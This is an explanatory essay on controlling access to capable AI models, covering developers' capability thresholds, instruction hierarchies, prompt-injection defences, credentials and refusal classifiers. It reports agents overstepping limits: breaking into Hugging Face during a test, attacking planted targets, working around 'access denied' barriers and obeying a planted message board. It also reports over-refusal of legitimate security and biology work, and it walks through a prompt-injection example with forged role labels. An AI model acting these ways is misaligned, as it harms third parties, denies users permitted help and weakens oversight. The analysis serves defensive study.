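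Evidence of real misuse avoids most of this guesswork, since it shows that attackers exist and that they chose this tool. When OpenAI released its newest hacking model in November 2026, it said it was seeing more attempts to misuse its models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. But attempts can fail, and a provider only sees what happens on its own service. Waiting for evidence of misuse is reasonable for email fraud, where each loss is small and the provider can tighten its rules as cases come in, but it would be a terrible policy for biological weapons, because the first case could be catastrophic.

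### The developers' levels

Large developers mostly define their thresholds by dangerous capabilities, and use the tests above as evidence of whether a model has reached them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories: cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further measures.

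OpenAI's definitions use two technical terms. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one with extra protections against attack. The definition of High capability in cybersecurity comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*.

| Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cybersecurity) | Write working remote attacks on zero-days in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites |
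| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Find zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Meaningfully help novices create known severe threats |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full engineering cycle without a human |
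| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, make and use new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level (cyber) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

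Outsiders can at least read and dispute these definitions, which they can't do with the US government's classified threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar pairs of biological capability levels, with the lower covering amateurs and known threats and the upper covering experts and new threats. Google DeepMind's level instead depends on how much harm the model would add, so a model above the level one year could fall below it in a later year if attackers acquired equally good tools elsewhere.

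A model that reaches a capability level must have safeguards, but these need not include a limit on who may use it. At the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development and internal use. OpenAI chooses the safeguards. In biology, where it treats Astra as High, it relies on refusals, blocks and account bans for the general public. In cybersecurity, it adds a programme that gives vetted users more capability.

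Toh and Jain note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use their levels to trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Stronger security mostly means protecting the weights from theft, which matters even if nobody outside the company can use the model. CB-1 and CB-2 don't explain the best-known access limit, the one on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic imposed out of concern about software flaws.

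### OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026

OpenAI's cyber ratings went from High to Critical in about seven months. It had already said it was planning as if each new model could reach High. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

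In July, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability but still argued for giving many people access (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Its tests suggested that the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. This gave defenders an advantage, though OpenAI warned that the advantage might shrink as models got better at attacking.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It moved tests into isolated environments, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could take actions. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI took these steps before it had settled the rating, and none of them restricted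 customers, since they didn't have the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the rating on 1 September. The most direct evidence came from two tests on widely used, hardened software. Astra received a goal, the source code and standard research tools. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. In one test, Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the other test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of an operating system.

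An outside test by Irregular, a security company, gave a less clear-cut result. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its successes were zero-day attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

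"Hardened" evidently doesn't mean the same thing in both sets of tests. OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" critical systems without giving a number, and one browser plus one operating system is not obviously many. I think the rating was still reasonable, because tests only give a lower bound on what a model can do, and an attacker with more time or better tools might get further. But the rating required judgement, and another company could have stayed at High given the same results.

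OpenAI began releasing Astra to the public two days after its Critical rating, but at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and testing software flaws. It rated the model Critical too, and released it only to vetted customers. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified flaws, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI reported both scores itself, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautions that independent verification is limited.

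A comparison of two general-purpose models with the specialist versions built on them suggests that the rating did little to determine who got access:

| Rating | General-purpose model | Specialist hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| High | GPT-5.6 Sol: public | GPT-5.6-Cyber: vetted users only |
| Critical | GPT-6 Astra: public, with advanced hacking limited | GPT-6 Cyber: vetted users only |

At either level, only vetted users got the specialist models. These models will do things the public models refuse. Jungco (2026) reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Access therefore seems to depend more on whether a version will carry out an attack than on the level its developer assigned it. The level has more clearly affected how OpenAI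 handles a model before release.

### Combining several measures

Ability is only part of what makes a system dangerous. A model that answers questions about a power grid and one that can operate the grid might know exactly the same things. Toh and Jain propose placing each system in one of three tiers after judging it on four axes:

- Capability, measured by compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests, with the last of these carrying the most weight near the top.
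- Autonomy, on a scale from 0, for a system that only responds to prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs.
- The consequences of failure in its field, which are greater in areas such as biological design, defence and financial markets.
- Its declared purpose and demonstrated safety, including whether its safeguards survive an attempt to train them away.

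Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may use its systems anonymously or download them. Tier 2 is for research and development, with checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems and is open only to vetted organisations, with records of who used what. If T_C, T_A, T_D and T_S are the tiers that the four axes indicate, the system's overall tier is

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

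This means a system's overall tier is the highest tier it receives on any criterion. Suppose a university offers a small AI tutor for protein design. Assessors might put it in tier 1 for autonomy and purpose, tier 2 for capability and tier 3 for its field. The tutor would then be a tier 3 system, and most of the students it was meant for couldn't use it. A developer can't avoid this by calling the system educational, because a modest purpose never lowers the tier.

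The rule is simple, and it stops a developer from offsetting a serious danger on one axis with good results on the others. But it makes overrating likely. If each of the four axes had an independent 10% chance of rating a harmless system too high, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. The rule can also underrate a system that is near the top of tier 2 on every axis, because that combination might be more dangerous than a single tier 3 result.

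It is also cruder than OpenAI's approach of rating each category separately. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in self-improvement, so OpenAI can limit advanced hacking and leave the rest of the model open to everyone. Under the highest-wins rule, Astra's hacking ability would put the whole model in tier 3, and someone who wanted help with a tax form would need vetting. A regulator could apply the tiers to individual capabilities instead, but Toh and Jain describe them as tiers for systems.

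The scheme is an untested proposal. Toh and Jain give no numerical cut-offs between the tiers, and they describe their curves relating access to capability as illustrative. They also give a more general formula, which sets access as wide as possible while keeping expected risk below a regulator's limit. Using it would require an estimate of how risk changes with access, which is hard to get from any of the tests above. The formula also has no term for the benefits people lose when access is restricted, so a regulator following it would not take into account how useful a system is.

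### Acting before the evidence is in

Since no test settles whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer has to act on a probability. A temporary restriction is worthwhile, on average, when the probability that the model is dangerous enough to restrict is greater than the cost of the restriction divided by the harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous. In an invented example, holding a model back for a month costs $50 million and would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm if the model is dangerous. The break-even probability is then 5%. When the possible harm is much larger than the cost of waiting, a developer should restrict the model long before it is confident that the model is dangerous.

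This supports a trigger like "cannot rule out". In Astra's case, 25 days passed between that announcement and the final rating. A false alarm would have delayed OpenAI by less than a month, while a release followed by a Critical rating could have given attackers the capability.

Still, the phrase doesn't state how large p has to be. Taken literally, it would cover a 1% chance as well as a 60% chance. It also gets easier to satisfy as tests become less informative, because a company that can no longer measure an ability can't rule it out. OpenAI treats Astra's biological rating of High as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies with people might change it. A temporary precaution can easily become permanent unless the developer specifies which results would lift it.

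Restricting access too early does harm, even when the developer can reverse the decision later. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many security workers were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. If a defender can't get help for a month, an attacker may find the flaw and break in first, and lifting the restriction won't undo the break-in.

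Caution also slows developers' work and uses computing power. In August OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These burdens give companies a reason to set thresholds high or interpret them leniently.

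A threshold has already triggered safeguards too late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. The agents ran on models from the GPT-5.6 generation, which OpenAI rated High, and the company's framework required safeguards on internal use only at Critical. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test, and its later tests suggested that they would have prevented the attack. So models below the Critical threshold caused the kind of harm that threshold was meant to guard against. Limiting who could use the models wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was the only user.

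### Why a fixed level goes out of date

Even if a threshold is perfect when a developer publishes it, the danger from a given ability will change, because uplift depends on what attackers could do without the model and on how well their targets can defend themselves.

A model becomes less useful to an attacker if the makers of browsers and operating systems fix most of the flaws it can find. GPT-6 Cyber helped OpenAI's researchers write working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, and OpenAI sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers along with proposed patches. Once users install such patches, a model that can find only those flaws poses little threat to them. OpenAI's definitions allow for this to some extent, since the standard for a hardened system rises over time. Compute thresholds and tests that use a fixed list of old flaws don't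 account for better defences.

Restricting access to a model also achieves little if anyone can download another with the same ability, because an attacker who fails vetting can use that one instead. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that, according to some security researchers, even the limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders put those defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. A developer could respond by measuring each new model against the best freely available one. But if every company did this, each could justify a slightly more dangerous release by pointing to the last one, and the accepted level of danger would keep rising without anybody deciding that it should.

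A falling price has the opposite effect. OpenAI's Linux project reportedly cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful attack was about a third of its predecessor's, assuming the same price per unit of text. Neither High nor Critical includes a price, so a model that can do something for $100,000 gets the same rating as one that can do it for $100. The cheaper model is likely to be much more dangerous, because more people can afford to use it and to try again when they fail.

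OpenAI's scale also has no level above Critical. A future model could be far better at hacking than Astra and get the same rating, much as two models can both score 100% on a benchmark that is too easy for them. By November the company was relying more on other tests of readiness. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public. It also describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. Under this approach the developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate for each new model, even if the model's rating hasn't changed.

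## Whose instructions the model treats as binding

A model receives the provider's rules, the operator's settings, the user's request and any web pages it opens as a single stream of text. It needs an order of authority to determine which parts of that text count as commands and which command to follow when two conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish such an order and train their models to follow it.

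### Who outranks whom

OpenAI's rules give every policy and instruction an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI describes the result as a fairly small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that people can change.

| Authority level | What belongs to it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's most basic fixed rules | Nobody in a conversation |
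| System | OpenAI's other fixed rules and instructions | OpenAI, but not operators or users |
| Developer | The operator's instructions | OpenAI |
| User | The user's instructions and some of OpenAI's defaults | OpenAI and the operator (the user can also change the defaults) |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weaker defaults | OpenAI, the operator and the user |
| No authority | Web pages, files, tool results, other agents' messages | Does not apply, since these are not commands |

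The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out these rules and defaults. The December version has the same root, system, developer and user levels, according to UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*.

A fixed rule prohibits the model from helping make a bomb, and neither the user nor the operator can override it. The model can "roast" a user who asks for it, because OpenAI's policy against abuse is only a default. But if the operator is a school that has told the model never to insult anyone, the model follows the school's instruction. When two instructions at the same level conflict, explicit ones take priority over implicit ones, and then later ones over earlier ones, according to thezvi's summary of an earlier version of OpenAI's rules.

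Under Anthropic's rules, its Claude models also have three principals: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators can adjust Claude's behaviour a good deal within Anthropic's limits, and users decide matters that concern their own lives. Anthropic may add guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity requests, and Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness. But the guidelines must never conflict with what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. As Lawfare points out, the constitution's values override any other instruction from Anthropic or users.

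Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than a strict ranking of instructions does. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules for itself and handle cases those rules would miss, although there are some things Claude should never do. A ranking makes it easier to predict and test which instruction the model will follow. Judgement should work better in situations nobody planned for, but it makes the model's behaviour harder for outsiders to predict. thezvi thinks people do want a strict chain of command to some extent, at least for now, but he complains that OpenAI's examples tend to have obvious answers and so don't show where the line is.

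Fixed rules bind vetted users too. A security tester can't persuade the model to break one, even if everything the tester says is true. To give that person more access, OpenAI has to change its own instructions or provide a different model, as it did with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Text with no authority

Web pages, files and messages from other agents have no authority by default because anyone can write them. The model can still use a page as information. A user can also give a page some authority, for example by asking the model to follow the installation steps on it, but can't give it more authority than the user has.

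Nobody can sort text into commands and information by its wording alone. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes the same email arriving in two conversations. In both, the system message (the provider's top-level instructions) forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The email is plain data in one conversation, but in the other the context turns it into a directive to share those details, and the model should ignore that directive. When a model treats untrusted text of this kind as a command, security researchers call it an indirect prompt injection.

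Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the ranking. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order from the highest, and let C_i be the set of responses that role i would accept. Then

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if at least one response is in both sets, and B_i = B_(i−1) otherwise.

Each role can narrow the range of responses that higher roles allow, but can't widen it. Suppose the provider forbids revealing a PIN, the operator wants answers in French, and the user asks for the PIN. The first two instructions allow any French response that doesn't contain the PIN. None of those would satisfy the user, so the model refuses in French.

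Taken literally, the formula would sometimes make the model ignore requests it could safely fulfill. If the user asked for the PIN and for directions to the bank, no permitted response would satisfy both requests, so the model would ignore the request for directions too. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a single message can contain several instructions. A sensible model applies the rule to each instruction separately.

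### Training the model to follow the order

Wallace and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2024. They ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. They trained models to follow lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher ones and to ignore those that conflicted. OpenAI later added a level for the operator.

The training can teach a model the wrong behavior. A model that refuses whenever it sees a password will do well on a test of protecting passwords, but it will also refuse people who are entitled to the password. If another AI model grades the answers, the model in training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

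Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed their method to avoid both problems. They use simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or including the word "kiwi". Each task has a fixed higher-ranking instruction and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the blank with an attack. It tests the attack on the current version of the model being trained and revises it based on the result, within a limited number of tries. The model being trained then answers the finished attack several times, and the program's grades determine which answers the training reinforces. As the model improves, the attacker has to find better attacks. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, and the program grades a refusal of these as a failure.

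The researchers used this method on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resisting human attackers who adapt their attempts | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Following the provider over the operator | 86% | 86% |
| Following the operator over the user | 83% | 95% |
| Answering permitted requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
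| Win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. But human attackers still succeeded about 12% of the time, and the model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation. The training also made no difference to conflicts between the provider and the operator, which matters for access control because an operator may be the one trying to unlock something.

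Other researchers have changed different parts of the process. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains the model to reason about how its instructions relate before it starts the task. *HIPO* (2026) trains the model to be as useful to the user as it can while treating the system message as a constraint. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting instructions for processing text, each with a small program that carries it out. Running both programs produces a right and a wrong answer for the model to learn from, so nobody has to write or judge the answers. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has Claude use the principles in the constitution to critique and revise its own answers during training.

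GPT-6 Astra has the highest scores. OpenAI reports that it resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. It also resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% before. Even this low failure rate matters, because an agent may read many pages. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, at least one of 100 attacks would succeed about 19% of the time, compared with 98% at the earlier rate.

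OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker it used in these tests, so unfamiliar attacks might succeed more often. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks it had selected from its own competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the kinds of harmful action tested, was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but still a high risk for an agent with access to a bank account.

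OpenAI tested whether models obey other agents by giving each model a browsing task and letting it find a message board with instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

### A claimed licence and a planted order

Suppose a programming school runs a tutoring product on a hosted model. In the product's settings, the school states that all users are students and that the model must not write working attack code. A user says she is a licensed security tester and asks for an exploit for a published flaw. The model looks up the flaw and opens a page with a message telling AI systems that the user is authorised and that they must write the exploit and post it on a public site.

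The model should start with the provider's rules, which in this example allow attack code only for approved accounts. The school's settings are stricter, so the model should follow them when the user's request conflicts with them. Her claim to have a licence is information about her and may well be true, but it doesn't let her override the school's settings. The line on the web page has no authority, even though it supports her request. The model can still explain in general terms how the flaw works, list the affected versions and help her install the fix. It should probably also tell her about the planted line.

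If the school's settings didn't mention attack code, the provider's rule would apply. If the settings described her as a verified tester, the school would be vouching for her, and the provider would have to decide how far to trust the school. The model can't check the school's statement either, but the provider knows the school wrote it and can close the school's account.

The model can, however, accept an unverified claim that would reduce someone's access, because an attacker gains nothing by making one. If the user had said she was 14 and asked for simpler, safer answers, the model could have agreed without checking her age.

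OpenAI gives a real example of a similar request, in which someone asks GPT-5.5 to write a demonstration attack for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, the service flags the chat and directs the person to apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for authorised security work. The person can get help by changing the account's status, which is much harder to fake than a claim in the chat.

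### Authority from outside the conversation

The main weakness of any order of authority is that a model can't check who wrote the text it reads. A hospital and a thief can send the same request, and if claiming to be a licensed tester were enough to get a request approved, thieves would make that claim too.

Suppose 100 people ask a model for an exploit and all claim to be testers, but 10 are thieves. If the model accepts the claim, it helps all 10 thieves, and if it rejects the claim, it turns away 90 real testers. If the provider instead checks identities outside the conversation, and the check passes 95% of the testers and one in five thieves (the same error rate for attackers as in the earlier invented example), about 86 testers and two thieves get help. Training alone can't achieve this, because both groups send the model the same words.

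Authority has to come through an authenticated channel, meaning one that only the right party can use. In a hosted service, the user signs in and the server looks up the account's status, which the provider set after its identity checks. The user can't change this record, whatever they type in a message. The server can then put the status in a part of the model's input that outranks the user's message.

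*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level order that places settings specific to the user between the operator's instructions and the user's message. The extra level makes training harder because five levels can conflict in ten pairs, compared with six for four levels.

The labels on the text must also be correct. An attacker can forge the markers that separate one role's text from another's, so that a tool result looks like a message from a role with more authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training gives text with a privileged label more influence over the model. A model that has learned the order of authority among roles well may therefore be easier to control with a forged label than one that ignores labels. So the software around the model has to attach the labels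 and remove any forged ones.

Enforcing the status without relying on the model is safer still. If the server never connects an unapproved account to a specialist hacking model, tricking the general model won't unlock the specialist one. International Business Times Australia reports that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must by default come from approved networks. A thief with a stolen key would therefore usually need access to the customer's network too. OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

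### Agents acting on someone's behalf

An agent that books flights or tests servers also has to prove its authority to other computers. The crude way is to give it the user's password, but then it can do everything the user can until someone changes the password. A delegated credential is a separate digital pass that identifies the person the agent is acting for, lists what the agent may do (its scope), and expires. The receiving service checks the credential before acting on a request, so its decision doesn't depend on what the model has been reading.

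An agent should have a permission only if the user holds it, the user has delegated it and the operator allows it. Suppose a tester has permission to examine five of a client's servers. She delegates two of them to an agent until Friday, and the operator's product allows scanning but not deleting. The agent can then scan those two servers until Friday. If a planted message tells it to delete files on a third server, that server will reject the request even if the model follows the message. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, it should give that agent a credential no broader than its own.

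Without limits on whose instructions an agent follows, an outsider can use the agent's authority. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate privileges uses them for someone who lacks them. Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces the damage but doesn't always prevent it. An agent that answers email needs permission to read messages and send replies, which is enough to forward a private message to a stranger.

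An agent can ask the user to confirm riskier actions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop for approval, such as before making purchases. The company tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks was about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). The policy works only if the model follows it, so a bank that refuses to send money until the account holder approves the payment in the bank's app offers stronger protection.

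### Going beyond the orders

A model that takes orders only from the right people can still do more than they asked. Real models sometimes overstep in this way while pursuing a legitimate task, but the argument from obedience assumes that a system does what its commander wants.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its users set. In tests without the safety instructions it normally gets, the model exceeded that scope in 0.07% of graded runs, International Business Times Australia reports. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did so in 5.51%. That is roughly an eightyfold reduction, though both figures come from OpenAI. Even at the lower rate, 1,000 independent runs would have about a 50% chance of including at least one violation.

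A single violation can be serious. In July 2026, models broke into Hugging Face while working on a test that OpenAI itself had given them.

OpenAI has since tested whether models will attack something outside their task when the task itself is too hard. It chose very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which the models were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did, but the test covered only two planted services. In another test, where models ran into barriers such as "access denied" errors, Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the model.

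Sometimes the instructions are also unclear. The UK AI Security Institute asked agents to break into three connected simulated networks. Its instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but the agents also had live internet access to download tools. The institute meant them to attack only the simulated networks. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which agents went further, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. A network filter that allowed downloads from a few approved sites and blocked everything else would have made the boundary depend much less on how the models interpreted their instructions.

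## Sorting requests and unlocking capabilities for some users

A provider that knows which accounts belong to vetted users still has to recognise which requests it should answer only for them. Most requests are easy to sort. Any user can be given a birthday poem, and a recipe for nerve gas should be refused even to vetted users. The difficult requests are in between. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so might someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous.

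Wybitul calls this the dual-use dilemma. When a researcher and an attacker send the same request, like the hospital and the thief, a system that looks only at the text can either refuse both, which turns away the researcher (an over-refusal), or answer both, which may help the attacker (an under-refusal). Judging under-refusals one at a time understates their harm, because an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each seem innocent.

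Current models answer some requests they should refuse and refuse some they should answer. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, and seven of them refused only 9% to 73% of the time. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished them better, refusing 71 and 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Even the refusals of toxin stand-ins aren't clearly correct, because screening is defensive work and a company that checks DNA orders would want an answer in all 200 cases.

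### Categories, checks and graded responses

Wybitul's solution is to refuse these in-between requests by default and let users unlock particular kinds of knowledge by proving something about themselves.

The provider first works with experts to define content categories, which group sensitive topics by field and level of risk. In Wybitul's illustration for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR are moderate risk, and viral surface proteins are high risk. Existing schemes such as biosafety levels mostly rate whole organisms, so the experts would have to break these schemes down into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece is used for harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it lists the ingredients of some weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

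The verification a user needs then depends on the category. Low-risk material requires none. Moderate-risk material requires an identity check, mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. High-risk material requires a professional credential, such as a biosafety certificate.

When the model writes an answer, a classifier checks whether the answer belongs to a restricted category. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials. Wybitul has the system classify the answer because that is what the user would get, and a vague question can produce a very specific answer.

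The last part is a set of graded responses for users who lack the credential. If the classifier has high confidence that a request is restricted, the system refuses and tells the user which check would unlock the answer. If the classification is uncertain, the system can let the model finish but log the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it. Repeated violations can lead to tighter restrictions.

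Anthropic now runs something similar. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes four categories for its Opus 5.5 model, with different consequences:

| Category | What happens to a flagged request | Programme for vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers | Cyber Verification Program, which doesn't yet include Opus 5.5 |
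| Biology, such as virology and toxicology | A weaker model, Opus 5, answers | Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Building leading language models | Opus 5 answers | None listed |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | The service blocks the request | None listed |

Passing a request to a weaker model makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, which may still block the request. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document that the user didn't write can trigger the switch to the weaker model.

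Wybitul argues that access controls can reduce over-refusals without making legitimate users worse off. If the provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, anyone who declines is simply refused as before. I think this is right about users, but safety could still suffer, because an attacker with a stolen or borrowed credential may pass a verification check where a blanket refusal would have stopped them. Wybitul replies that providers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of attackers, which amounts to assuming that L in the earlier inequality is small.

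Reducing under-refusals inconveniences legitimate users, because they have to verify themselves for answers they now get freely. Wybitul estimates how many people this would affect by imagining a very crude system that requires verification for every question related to pathogens. He finds that it would affect only 0.85% of queries.

The estimate comes from a dataset of 1 million conversations on the Free and Pro tiers of Claude.ai, grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" and "neuro", after excluding some obvious false matches. The list is broad enough to catch neuroscience, so it probably overstates the share of pathogen questions among these users. But it leaves out customers who reach the model through the API, and biotechnology companies may ask far more of them. An average of 0.85% is also compatible with a virologist having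 to verify for nearly everything. (Verification would be a one-time job, though, so a virologist with the right certificate might hardly notice.)

Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal and didn't build or test it. The 0.85% figure measures how much friction the system might cause, and there is no estimate of how many attackers it would stop.

### How many flags are false

A classifier can be right about more than 99% of requests and still be wrong about a large share of the ones it flags. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, and 85,000 of them (0.85%) belong to a restricted category. A classifier that catches 99% of those correctly flags 84,150. The number of false flags depends on its error rate on the other 9,915,000 requests.

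Wybitul puts the error rate of existing classifiers at around 0.5%, citing *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a system Anthropic developed to block help with weapons. That paper reports a slightly lower figure, a 0.38 percentage point increase in the refusal rate, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flags 0.05% of real traffic.

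| Error rate on ordinary requests | Ordinary requests flagged | Ordinary share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 49,600 | 37% |
| 0.38% | about 37,700 | 31% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 6% |

At the current rate, then, about one flag in 18 would be a mistake. The 0.05% counts every flag, including correct ones, so the true rate of false flags must be lower. However, Cunningham and colleagues measured it on a classifier for the narrow subject of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A category as broad as pathogen biology has many more borderline cases, so a classifier for it might do much worse.

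A different problem with narrow categories is that true cases are rare. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were real attempts to get help with a weapon, the same classifier would catch 99 of them but also flag about 5,000 ordinary requests, so about 98% of its flags would be false. A provider could reasonably take a closer look after such a flag, but it would be a very poor reason to ban someone automatically.

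Cunningham and colleagues reduced both errors and computation by using two classifiers in sequence. The first takes little computation, so it checks every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which decides whether to block it. Since the first classifier can't block anything itself, it can be oversensitive. In the final system, it is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers inside the main model as it writes. Both classifiers judge an answer together with the question that led to it. This takes about 40 times less computation than running one strong classifier on everything. Wybitul mentions that a classifier is often less capable than the model it guards and can miss things the model can handle. A probe may also help with this weakness.

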